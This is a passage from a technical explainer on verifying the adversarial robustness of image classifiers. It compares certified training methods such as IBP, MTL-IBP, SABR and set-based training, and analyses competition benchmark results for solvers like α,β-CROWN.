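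The same paper compares MTL-IBP with CC-IBP, which averages the margins and then computes one loss from the result. For a convex loss function such as cross-entropy, the CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss at the same α.

Even a tiny α can matter. When the lowest bound is far below zero, the IBP loss is roughly that bound with its sign reversed. In a hypothetical example where the bound is −50 and the loss under attack is 0.5, α = 0.01 makes the two terms about equal. The gradient of the IBP loss also stays at nearly full strength as long as the bound is well below zero, whereas the adversarial gradient shrinks once the network classifies the attacked image correctly with high confidence.

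SABR, another training method, reaches a similar compromise by running an attack and applying IBP only to a small box around the point it finds. If that box is a tenth as wide as the full region, the intervals in the first layer are a tenth as wide too. SABR's loss is not a valid bound on the worst case, because it doesn't cover the rest of the region. When α is below 1, the MTL-IBP loss isn't guaranteed to be a valid bound either, although one of its terms is.

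With both methods, a solver produces the proof after training. De Palma describes this as a change in the field. Earlier networks were easy to verify with the bounds used to train them, while newer ones rely on branch and bound to close a gap that their training leaves by design.

### What verifiability costs in accuracy

Raising α generally increases verified accuracy but lowers standard accuracy, the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. De Palma writes that adversarially trained networks still do significantly better than certifiably trained ones on both standard accuracy and resistance to actual attacks. So certified training makes a network somewhat less robust in practice, but lets a solver prove more of its robustness.

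α does not set a fixed trade-off between accuracy and verified accuracy, because it interacts with other settings. Kaulen and colleagues found that α was very important for MTL-IBP on every dataset and radius they tried, but that the training radius and the attack radius often mattered too. Comparing two methods at one setting each can therefore be misleading. One may look more accurate only because its developers chose to give up more verified accuracy.

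To solve this, the team compared the methods over the whole range of trade-offs. For each method, an optimiser ran three searches of 100 trials each, varying all the settings together. The team then kept the networks on the Pareto front, the ones that no other network beats on one kind of accuracy without losing on the other.

Poor tuning explains some of the accuracy that networks seemed to lose when trained to be verifiable. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six percentage points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 over the best earlier results for the method, and SABR gained more than one point in both standard and verified accuracy. On TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, MTL-IBP gained about two points in both. One of the main changes there was a smaller α than earlier work had used.

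At 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, contributed networks to the combined front, and the differences between them were modest. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were even the best choice when standard accuracy was the priority. At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP reached the combined front. The newer methods have thus improved the trade-off between standard accuracy and verifiability mainly for small perturbations.

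De Palma tries to reduce it further by having the network learn from an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture. During certified training, an extra loss penalises the distance between the student's and teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer. The student must match the teacher over the whole input region, so the strictest version of the penalty uses IBP limits. If the teacher's value for a feature is 1 and the student's interval is [0.6, 1.2], the penalty is the larger of 0.4² and 0.2², which is 0.16.

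The distillation loss favors a narrow interval around a value that was useful to the teacher network, whereas an ordinary IBP loss does not penalize a narrow interval at zero. This difference may be why distillation helps. De Palma reports significantly better trade-offs, with students reaching much higher verified accuracy than their teachers.

### Six networks and 60,000 questions

Konstantin Kaulen, the Pareto study's lead author, also proposed the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark. The benchmark has six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Three use CNN-7, a convolutional architecture that most certified training papers use, and three use wider versions of it.

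Before choosing any instances, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first three columns of figures below are the results reported by Ladner and colleagues. The last column, calculated from these, gives timeouts as a share of the images the solver didn't falsify.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts | Timeouts among images not falsified |
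|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 3.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 7.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 12.4% |

In total, the solver timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, or 4.99%. Those timeouts alone took 832 hours of computing, almost 35 days.

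The 4.99% timeout rate understates how hard the networks are to verify, because it counts misclassified images, which are their own counterexamples and need no search. α,β-CROWN timed out on 8.2% of the roughly 36,700 images that the networks classify correctly. It timed out on 10.6% of the 28,251 images that it didn't falsify, where a proof might exist, even with 1,000 seconds and a network trained to be verifiable.

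The wide network at 2/255 is the worst case. Its verified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard CNN-7's because the solver timed out more often, but the figures don't show it to be less robust. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the solver found counterexamples for about the same share, 12.6% for the wide network and 13.1% for the standard one. If both networks are robust on every image where the solver timed out, the wide network is robust on 74.6% of images and the standard one on 72.6%.

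### Why widening made a difference at 2/255 and not at 8/255

Even after certified training, the wide network timed out at twice the rate of the standard one at 2/255. Size can't be the whole explanation, because at 8/255 it had 132 timeouts and the standard network had 134.

The solver times out less often at 8/255 partly because fewer images are left on which it could time out. The networks misclassify more than 40% of the test images at that radius, and the solver falsifies another 20% or so. The wide network at 2/255 has 11 times as many timeouts as the one at 8/255, but only five times as many as a share of the images not falsified. The difference in remaining images doesn't explain why widening doubled the timeout rate at one radius and left it unchanged at the other.

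Chance in the choice of test images is also unlikely to explain so large an increase, from 658 to 1,433 timeouts. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because each row of the table describes a single network, and another training run with the same settings might have given a different rate.

The networks may also differ in more than width. At 2/255, the wide network has higher standard accuracy and lower verified accuracy than the standard network, as it would if it were trained with a smaller α. The benchmark's description doesn't give α or the other training settings. If Kaulen tuned each network separately, the comparison mixes the effects of width and those settings.

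Different settings probably don't fully explain this, because on TinyImageNet the wide network is slightly better on both kinds of accuracy and still has 70% more timeouts. A more promising explanation is that the effect of width depends on how strongly training enforces the IBP bound. In the network built from copies of the two-neuron example, 40 copies with output weights of 0.01 need no splits. With 80 copies and the same weights, the bound gap doubles, and the solver needs 21 splits and about two million leaves. Training with a strong IBP term would shrink the weights further in response to the wider intervals, but training with a weak one might not, since the larger network does just as well under attack.

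The Pareto study fits this explanation. At 8/255, where plain IBP was competitive, a strong IBP term has little disadvantage compared with the alternatives, so well-tuned networks are likely to be trained with one. At 2/255, only the methods that mix in an attack reached the Pareto front. The study's CROWN-IBP results also fit the explanation, since at 8/255 it was essential to put almost no weight on that method's tighter linear bounds by the end of training.

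This is still a hypothesis. To test it, someone would have to train both widths several times at the same α and compare their bound gaps.

### How 60 instances came to represent 60,000

Kaulen sorted the 60,000 results by α,β-CROWN's running time, then drew ten instances for each network: two that the solver decided within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. The benchmark therefore contains 18 timeouts among its 60 instances, or 30%, whereas a random draw of 60 would have averaged three.

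| | All test images | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 60,000 | 60 |
| Decided within 1,000 seconds during selection | 57,006 (95.0%) | 42 (70%) |
| Timed out during selection | 2,994 (5.0%) | 18 (30%) |
| Decided by α,β-CROWN in the competition | not run | 38 (63.3%) |

In the competition, α,β-CROWN verified 27 instances and falsified 11, solving 63.3% of the benchmark. It failed on the remaining 36.7%, but these failures made up only 5% of the test images, so treating the benchmark result as the solver's success rate on certifiably trained networks would overestimate its failures about sevenfold.

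The benchmark also obscures differences between networks because it includes three timeouts from each, whether the network had 132 or 1,433. One sampled timeout therefore represents 44 images for the wide network at 8/255 and 478 for the wide network at 2/255.

Weighting each instance by the number of images it represents would correct for this, but the competition report gives only the size of the timeout group. Without the sizes of the three faster groups, nobody can convert the competition result into a rate for the full test set. This matters mainly for the other solvers, because the selection run measured the rate directly only for α,β-CROWN.

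### The effect of shorter time limits

If all 60 instances had kept the 1,000-second limit, the benchmark would have needed almost 17 hours. The competition allows six hours, so the average limit was 360 seconds. Some instances had longer limits, since α,β-CROWN took 518 seconds on one proof and NeuralSAT took 531 on another.

The shorter limits seem to explain why α,β-CROWN decided 38 instances in the competition after deciding 42 of the same 60 during selection. The results list the instances in blocks of ten, and the running times suggest that the instances in each block are ordered by selection group, from fastest to timeouts. If so, the solver again decided 36 of the 42, and the six it missed were all in the slowest of the decided groups, where a shorter limit would be most likely to cause timeouts.

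It also decided two of the 18 former timeouts, finding counterexamples to both in 12 and 29 seconds. Vibecheck found counterexamples to those two and a third, each in under nine seconds. Even SuperSimple's basic attack found counterexamples to two of the three.

On this reading, at least three of the 18 sampled timeouts occurred on images where the networks weren't robust, so no proof was possible. The attack in the selection run had missed the counterexamples. Some of the 2,994 timeouts probably also come from missed counterexamples. A stronger attack would then lower the timeout rate without making any proof easier, and the wide network's possible 74.6% at 2/255 is likely too high.

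Which proofs are hard also depends on the solver. For each of three properties in the last block, NeuralSAT needed 14 seconds, α,β-CROWN a little over a minute, and Vibecheck about four minutes. But across the whole benchmark, NeuralSAT proved 16 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 27. All the solvers together decided 39 of the 60 properties.

Kaulen and colleagues studied time limits more systematically. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the Pareto fronts unchanged, while the total time to verify networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. The extra time therefore has little effect on which networks rank best, although it can still raise each network's verified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep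 raising time limits to gain a few more proofs.

### How far to trust the published accuracies

Developers of certified training methods commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues call this "clearly problematic", but did the same in their main experiments to make their results comparable with earlier ones. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images for tuning and keeping the test images for the final measurement. For every method, the resulting front was strictly worse than the one tuned on the test set.

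Published verified accuracies are therefore likely to be higher than the same networks would achieve on new images. The six benchmark networks may have the same problem, since Kaulen trained them with the same software and cites the Pareto study as a source for the training. It is less clear whether tuning on the test set also lowers the timeout rate.

How the searches measured success may affect difficulty more directly. Running a complete solver on every trial network would have taken too long, so the optimiser scored networks by how many images could be verified using bounds that are quick to compute. It therefore favoured networks with small bound gaps. If the benchmark networks came from searches of this kind, they are probably easier to verify than MTL-IBP networks tuned for what a complete solver can eventually prove. The 5% timeout rate would then be lower than is typical of the method.

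### Whether "certifiably trained" means "easy"

A network labelled "certifiably trained" is not necessarily easy to verify, because the label covers a wide range of training methods. They range from plain IBP training, which produces networks that even IBP can often verify, to MTL-IBP with α close to zero, which is practically adversarial training. Kaulen and colleagues had to set minimum accuracies for their searches, including 40% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, partly to exclude settings that close to adversarial training.

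Even among six well-tuned networks from one method, α,β-CROWN left between 3.6% and 19.2% of unfalsified images undecided. Certified training made most images manageable for the solver, but the share that remained hard depends on the radius, the training settings and possibly the width. A reader can't infer that share from knowing only that a network had certified training.

Some instances may remain unsolved even as solvers improve. Developers choose α for the best combination of standard and verified accuracy, and a stronger solver lets them reach the same verified accuracy with a weaker IBP term. If they use each improvement to regain some standard accuracy, new certifiably trained networks will stay close to the limit of what solvers can prove.

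## The same architecture trained in different ways

Comparing benchmarks can't isolate the effect of training, because they also differ in architecture, data and perturbation radius. In a controlled comparison, only the training method changes, and the networks are all tested on the same properties. The competition has one benchmark of this kind, and researchers have run similar comparisons outside it.

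### The CORA benchmark

CORA is a solver from the Technical University of Munich. Its developers also proposed a benchmark called CORA, which was already in the 2024 contest that Brix and colleagues describe. The benchmark's nine networks all have seven hidden layers of 250 ReLU neurons each. The developers trained three networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), three on SVHN (photographed house numbers), and three on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained one network naturally, one with IBP, and one with their own method, set-based training.

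Ladner and colleagues list 60 properties and 180 instances for the benchmark, so each property appears three times on average. Most likely, the team picked 20 images per dataset and tested the same property on all three networks trained on that dataset. If so, the perturbation radius is the same across training methods by design.

The team wanted to encourage fast verification, because a proof that takes days is hard to justify in practice. The time limits total only 1.5 hours, an average of 30 seconds per instance. A solver might therefore be able to settle an undecided instance in this benchmark if it had a few minutes.

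### How set-based training works

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, introduced the method. It tracks sets of values through the network as zonotopes. A zonotope contains every point of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …

where c is the centre, each g is a fixed vector, and each β can take any value between −1 and 1. Since all the neurons share the same β's, a zonotope can represent two neurons that rise and fall together, which separate intervals can't.

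The two-neuron example from the first section shows the difference. There, h1 and h2 both equal ReLU(x), and y = 0.3 + h2 − h1. If x ranges over [0.2, 1], both neurons equal 0.6 + 0.4β. The β terms cancel and the zonotope gives y = 0.3 exactly, where IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5. If x ranges over [−1, 1], both neurons are unstable, and each needs an error term of its own:

h = 0.25 + 0.5β + 0.25β′

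The shared β still cancels, but the two separate errors don't, so the enclosure of y runs from −0.2 to 0.8. Its lower end equals the best linear bound.

During training, the method computes such an enclosure of the network's outputs for the whole region around each training image. The loss depends on the enclosure's position, for accuracy, and on its size, for robustness. IBP training computes a single gradient at the worst corner of its output box, whereas set-based training gives every possible output its own gradient, pointing towards the centre of the enclosure. This shrinks the enclosure directly.

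If the two neurons again have an output weight a, the enclosure on [−1, 1] runs from 0.3 − 0.5a to 0.3 + 0.5a. Its width is a, so a penalty on the width reduces a, as the IBP loss does. A proof only needs the lower end to be positive, but the penalty also lowers the upper end, which may reduce accuracy.

Koller and his co-authors want networks that a solver can verify in polynomial time, without splitting. They contrast this with SABR, whose networks need branch and bound. They report that their method performs competitively. The nine networks in the CORA benchmark come from the paper's first round of experiments.

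### One architecture with three different outcomes

α,β-CROWN decided 84% of the CORA benchmark in 2026, but 127 of its 152 answers were counterexamples. It proved 25 properties, and Bright, a solver from the University of Kent, proved one more in under five seconds. All the entrants together left 27 instances undecided.

The published results number the instances from 0 to 179 but don't name the network for each. All 26 proofs are for instances in the sequence 2, 5, 8 and so on. If proofs were equally likely at every position, the odds of such a pattern would be about one in 850 billion, so the list almost certainly goes through the three networks for one image before moving to the next.

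Sorting the instances by position therefore gives three groups of 60, each presumably covering one training method. The table names the groups after their results, because the results don't show which training method each group used. Each cell gives the number of instances verified, falsified and undecided. An instance counts as verified or falsified if any solver gave that answer.

| Instances | Fragile group | Unresolved group | Provable group |
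|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 0 / 18 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 19 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| 60–119 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 |
| 120–179 | 0 / 19 / 1 | 0 / 18 / 2 | 6 / 11 / 3 |
| All | 0 / 57 / 3 | 0 / 39 / 21 | 26 / 31 / 3 |

The first 60 instances are probably the MNIST ones. Bright needed about 1.25 seconds for each counterexample there and about 2.75 seconds in the rest of the benchmark, which is consistent with MNIST inputs being a quarter of the size of the others.

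These 60 instances test three networks with identical architectures on what appear to be the same 20 properties. Solvers proved all 20 properties for one network, refuted 18 for another, and decided only one for the third. Even SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, proved 19 of the 20 for the first network. Size, architecture and input dimension can't explain these differences, so these instances are the contest's best evidence that training affects difficulty.

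The evidence has limits. Each method has only one network per dataset, so chance in a single training run could explain part of any difference. Instances 60 to 119 don't help distinguish the methods, because all three networks fail on all 20 images. Either the regions are too large for any of these methods, or the networks misclassify some of the images even without a perturbation. On instances 120 to 179, solvers falsified 11 of the 20 properties even in the provable group.

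### A fragile network can look easy

The decided share is 57 of 60, or 95%, in both the fragile group and the provable group, but solvers proved no properties in the fragile group and 26 in the provable one. Using the decided share to compare how easy the networks are to verify would make the two training methods look equally effective.

The shares match because a counterexample counts as a decision, and solvers find counterexamples quickly for fragile networks. In this benchmark, α,β-CROWN usually took less than 0.3 seconds to refute a property and at least a second to prove one. A short solving time therefore doesn't show that a network is easy to verify, since the first attack may have found a counterexample.

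The same measure also makes the unresolved group look worse than it is, because that group has the lowest decided share, 65%. On the first 60 instances, attacks succeeded on 18 images against the fragile network and on one against the unresolved network. The unresolved network may well be the more robust of the two, which would explain why solvers decided so few of its instances.

It helps to leave out the falsified instances and ask how many of the others solvers managed to prove. A proof might exist for each of these:

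| Group | Decided share | Not falsified | Proved among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 95% | 3 | 0 |
| Unresolved | 65% | 21 | 0 |
| Provable | 95% | 29 | 26 (90%) |

The provable group is now distinct from the others. The fragile group provides almost no information about provability, because only three of its properties could still be true. Finding out whether its networks are hard to verify would require testing properties on smaller input regions, where the networks are robust.

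The benchmark's implications for natural training depend on which group was naturally trained. It is very unlikely to be the provable group, because then natural training would have produced all the proofs and the two methods designed to make proofs easier would have produced none. If it's the fragile group, the benchmark shows that natural training gave networks with easily found counterexamples, but it provides almost no evidence about how hard they are to verify where they are robust. If it's the unresolved group, a naturally trained digit classifier withstood every attack on 19 of 20 images, and no solver could prove any of those properties in the time allowed. That would be direct evidence that natural training makes proofs hard. The benchmark's list of instances, which pairs each network with its properties, would settle which group was naturally trained.

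For each dataset, two of the three networks had IBP or set-based training, but at most one of the three has any proofs. So for every dataset, at least one network trained to be verifiable has no proofs, regardless of which training label belongs to which network.

### Equal radius, unequal margin

Using the same radius for every network makes the questions equal, but it doesn't show whether training made a network easier by raising the margin or by shrinking the initial bound gap. Four versions of the two-neuron network, each of the form y = k + a·h2 − a·h1 on the region [−1, 1], separate these effects:

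| Change | k (true margin) | a | Gap | First linear bound | Result without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | Undecided |
| Larger margin | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Verified |
| Smaller gap | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Verified |
| Negative margin | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | Falsified |

Three of the four changes lead to a quick answer, each for a different reason. Adversarial training could make a network easier to verify by changing only the margin, while certified training can change both the margin and the gap. The verified share at a fixed radius is not enough to distinguish these effects.

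Comparing networks at equal margins isn't meaningful, because margins have no common unit. Multiplying a network's last layer by ten multiplies both the margin and the gap by ten without changing any of the network's answers. The comparison has to use the ratio of margin to gap, which stays the same. If the ratio exceeds 1, a proof needs no search. An experimenter would have to use the lowest margin that an attack finds and treat the resulting ratio as an upper limit. The CORA results include no margins or bounds, so they don't show whether the provable group's proofs come from large margins, small gaps, or both.

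One of the competition's two vision transformers had only adversarial training and the other had an added IBP term, but they also differ in architecture and training radius. According to Ladner and colleagues, the adversarially trained one has two layers, uses patches of 16 pixels, and was trained for a radius of 2/255, while the other has three layers, uses patches of 8 pixels, and was trained for 1/255. Even with a complete breakdown of the results by network, a reader couldn't attribute a difference between them to the IBP term.

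### Earlier experiments with unstable neurons

Two papers from 2019 come closer to isolating what training changes. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translated verification into a problem that a commercial optimiser could solve. They gave each unstable neuron a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. If the neuron's sum z lies between l and u, its output h satisfies

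h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These conditions force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. A stable neuron doesn't need the variable a, so it adds nothing to the optimiser's search.

This method settled every MNIST test image for one classifier at ε = 0.1, finding counterexamples for 4.38% and proofs of robustness for the rest. The classifier had certified training, which is meant to make robustness provable, so the result is an early example of the competition's pattern of complete answers for networks trained this way.

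Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, then changed the training itself. They started from adversarial training and added terms to make the weights sparse, meaning mostly zero, and the neurons stable. For a neuron with limits l and u, the stability term is

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The product l·u of a neuron's lower and upper limits is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable, so lowering the stability term pushes both limits to the same side of zero. Sparse weights alone made some previously intractable problems tractable, and the stability term made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster.

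This is stronger causal evidence than the CORA benchmark, because the experimenters changed one component at a time and measured its effect. But it isn't evidence about natural or plain adversarial training, because the stability term trains the network to be easier for the solver to verify. The method isn't certified training in the strict sense either, since neither added term bounds the worst-case loss.

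### Veriphi

A recent comparison appears to contradict much of this. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, trained one small architecture with natural, adversarial and IBP training, and concluded that certified training works on MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training does far better. Their networks are fully connected ones that apply the same layers repeatedly, with about 191,000 parameters. For each radius they drew 512 test images at random and reported the percentage verified:

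| MNIST, ε | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBP | 18 | 47 | 77 | 78 | 75 |
| Adversarial | 30 | 43 | 63 | 65 | 60 |

| CIFAR-10, ε | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 82 | 55 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| IBP | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 94 | 90 | 80 | 67 | 58 |

The MNIST figures can't all be right. A region with radius 0.01 lies inside the region with radius 0.06 around the same image, so any proof for the larger one also covers the smaller one. The verified share therefore can't rise as the radius grows, yet for the IBP network it rises from 18% to 77%. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because with 512 images the standard error is about two percentage points. Either some of the measurements are wrong or the columns come from different networks.

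The CIFAR-10 figures do fall as the radius grows, but Deshmukh and his co-authors probably mislabel them as verified accuracy, which can't exceed standard accuracy. A verified accuracy of 94% would mean that a tiny fully connected network, adversarially trained for a radius of 8/255, classifies at least 94% of CIFAR-10 correctly. The much better convolutional networks in the competition's certified training benchmark classify about 57% correctly when trained for that radius. The 94% is more likely to be the share of images whose predicted label stays the same, whether or not it is correct, or the same share counted only among correctly classified images.

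If the figure does include images the network mislabels, a useless network can score well. For example, one that answers "cat" for every image would be 100% verified. This is the opposite of the fragile network's problem, and it also makes a network look easy for a reason unrelated to tight bounds. Standard accuracy would reveal the problem, but the paper doesn't report it next to each figure.

The training radii also differ. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial network was trained with a radius of 8/255 and the IBP network with 2/255. The largest test radius, 0.008, is about 2/255, so the adversarial network was trained on perturbations about four times as large as any in the test. Any difference between the two networks' results could therefore come from the method, the radius or both. On MNIST, every test radius is larger than either method's training radius, and the largest is 25 times the IBP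 radius.

The experiment also does not seem to use a complete search. The β technique in α,β-CROWN can only help once the solver has split the problem into subproblems. On one MNIST network, Deshmukh and colleagues verified 65% of images both with the α technique alone and with β added. The average time was 0.24 seconds, against a limit of 60 seconds. Very little splitting can have taken place, so the percentages mostly measure what the bounds can prove without it.

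Their stated test for a proof can also fail when the correct class always scores highest. It bounds each score separately and requires the lowest possible score of the correct class to exceed the highest possible score of every other class. Suppose the correct class scores 0.3 + h and a wrong class scores h, with h between 0.2 and 1. The correct class always scores 0.3 higher, but the test compares 0.5 with 1 and fails. Solvers normally avoid this problem by bounding the difference between the scores.

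Deshmukh and colleagues attribute the failure of IBP on CIFAR-10 to its larger inputs, because intervals widen as the number of inputs grows. They acknowledge that CIFAR-10 images are also more complex than digits, and propose separating the two effects by testing on clothing images of the same size as MNIST's. But input size alone can't explain the failure. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the competition's standard network trained with MTL-IBP has a verified accuracy of 66%, compared with 0% for the Veriphi IBP network. The MTL-IBP network also differs in being convolutional and in using an attack during training, but both networks have the same number of inputs.

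The training schedule is a more likely cause. Deshmukh and colleagues gradually raised the weight of the IBP term to 0.5, but they don't mention gradually raising the perturbation radius, which the original IBP method also did. Their IBP network behaves almost exactly like the naturally trained one at every CIFAR-10 radius, as it would if the IBP term had no effect on training.

The contrast between natural and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is harder to dismiss. At a radius of 0.004, about one grey level, solvers verified 13% of images for the naturally trained network and 80% for the adversarially trained one. The paper doesn't divide the naturally trained network's remaining 87% into falsified and undecided, so that network could be fragile, hard to verify, or both.

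The 80% also seems to conflict with the α,β-CROWN team's experience in 2022, when the team couldn't verify networks trained with adversarial training alone. Those were deep residual networks with several million parameters, where bounds loosen over many more layers. Adversarial training may raise the margins enough to make a small network provable but not a large one. Researchers could test this by training networks of both sizes at the same radius and recording the margins, first bounds and outcomes.

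## Networks trained without certification, measured on unfiltered test inputs

Adversarial training seems to make small image networks verifiable but leave larger ones almost entirely unverifiable by solvers. The evidence comes from papers that run solvers on the first few hundred images of a test set, without selecting images by difficulty. These papers also contain a little evidence about natural training.

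### A floor and a ceiling

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. It is rarely possible to measure directly, but a solver and an attack together can bracket it. Every proof concerns a truly robust image, so verified accuracy is a floor. Every counterexample rules an image out, so the share of images that survive an attack, or attack accuracy, is a ceiling:

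verified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a naturally trained digit classifier on 500 test images at ε = 0.05. The paper's figures imply that the network classified 490 images correctly and that an attack succeeded on 257 of those. The solver proved 140 of the remaining 233 robust and left 93 undecided, so robust accuracy is between 28.0% and 46.6%.

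If misclassified images count as falsified, 81% of the images were decided, but the solver found proofs for only 60% of the images where a proof was still possible.

Verified accuracy and attack accuracy reliably bracket a network's robust accuracy only if both are measured on the same images. De Palma lists a TinyImageNet network with a verified accuracy of 32.6% and an attack accuracy of 32.3%, which is impossible on a single set of images. The verified accuracy covers only the first 500 test images.

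### Networks that nobody trained to be verifiable

Dathathri and colleagues call a network verification-agnostic if nothing in its training was meant to make it easier to verify. The term covers both naturally and adversarially trained networks, so a reader could easily mistake results for one kind for results for the other. All their convolutional classifiers had at least some adversarial training.

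Those networks come in two sizes, CNN-A with about 200,000 parameters and CNN-B with about two million. "Adv" in a name means adversarial training. "Mix" means the loss weighted attacked and unmodified images equally, which is different from the mixed adversarial and certified training of the competition's CIFAR-100 networks. A "4" at the end means the team trained the network for a radius of 4.4/255, about twice the test radius.

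*Beta-CROWN* (2021) tested the β-CROWN solver, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, on seven of these networks. It used a radius of 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives percentages of test images.

| Network | Survived the attack | CROWN | Semidefinite solver, 2020 | β-CROWN, 2021 | Undecided by β-CROWN | β-CROWN, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv, ε = 0.3 | 76.5 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 70.5 | 6.0 | 21.1 |
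| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 50.0 | 35.5 | 39.6 | 44.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 53.0 | 23.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 11.5 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 65.0 | 21.5 | 32.8 | 46.5 | 18.5 | 32.2 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 9.5 | 11.6 |

The 2020 column comes from the earlier paper, which used 100 or 500 images per network. The other columns use 200, so their percentages have standard errors of up to 3.5 points. The 2020 solver left an average of 18.4% of images undecided, measured against the attack in its own paper. β-CROWN left 8.9%, so the undecided share roughly halved in a year.

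Computing time fell much further. The 2020 solver needed two to three hours on a graphics processor for each wrong label, or about 5,400 hours for 200 images. β-CROWN averaged less than a minute per image. *Beta-CROWN* gives a three-minute time limit for two other solvers on the same networks, and β-CROWN probably had the same limit.

### How solvers narrowed the gap

A linear relaxation encloses each ReLU separately. The 2020 solver used a semidefinite relaxation, which also keeps track of products of neuron values. If z is a neuron's sum and h its output, then h = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

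h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h(h − z) ≤ 0

The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and requires only that the matrix of these variables be positive semidefinite. All real products meet this condition, but so do some impossible ones. The condition links neurons that a linear relaxation would treat as independent. A standard solver would need about ten petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 neurons. Dathathri and colleagues found a method whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

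β-CROWN went back to the looser linear bounds and made up for them with a much faster search. Its main innovation is a cheap way to use the condition that defines each branch. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1], and in the branch where x ≥ 0 the output is 0.2 + x. Plain CROWN minimises this over the whole region and gets −0.8, at x = −1, which is outside the branch. β-CROWN subtracts βx for some β ≥ 0. Inside the branch this can only lower the expression, so the result is still a valid bound, and with β = 1 it is 0.2. Any non-negative β is safe, so the solver can stop tuning early without risking a false proof.

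On a small CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN explored branches about 4,000 times faster than BaBSR, an older solver built on linear programming. BaBSR explored about 1,000 branches in an average of 2,368 seconds, while β-CROWN explored 208,000 in 118 seconds. β-CROWN timed out on 3% of the properties, compared with 36% for BaBSR.

Some of the apparent progress came from a weak baseline. Dathathri and colleagues reported in 2020 that linear programming verified only 2.2% of images for CNN-B-Adv, but a year later plain CROWN verified 21.5%. Linear programming should do at least as well as CROWN if both start from the same lower and upper limits for each neuron, so the 2020 baseline probably started from looser limits. Looser limits widen the gap between each ReLU and the line that bounds it from above. *Beta-CROWN* found that a linear programming solver did much better with limits from CROWN than with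 limits from an older method.

Semidefinite bounds also benefit from better limits. On one adversarially trained digit classifier, replacing interval limits with CROWN limits raised the 2020 solver's verified accuracy from 83.0% to 91.2%, while accuracy under attack was 93.4%. So part of a gap that seems inherent to a relaxation can come from the limits used with it.

However, part of the gap is inherent. Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that methods which relax each neuron separately share a limit that better tuning can't overcome. β-CROWN is also subject to this limit within each branch. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the first bound propagation method that accepts arbitrary cutting planes. It takes these cuts from a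 mixed-integer optimiser, a solver for problems with either-or choices, and uses them to tighten the bound in each branch. α,β-CROWN now includes such cuts, so the 2021 column understates what current solvers could prove about these seven networks.

### What happens as training becomes more natural

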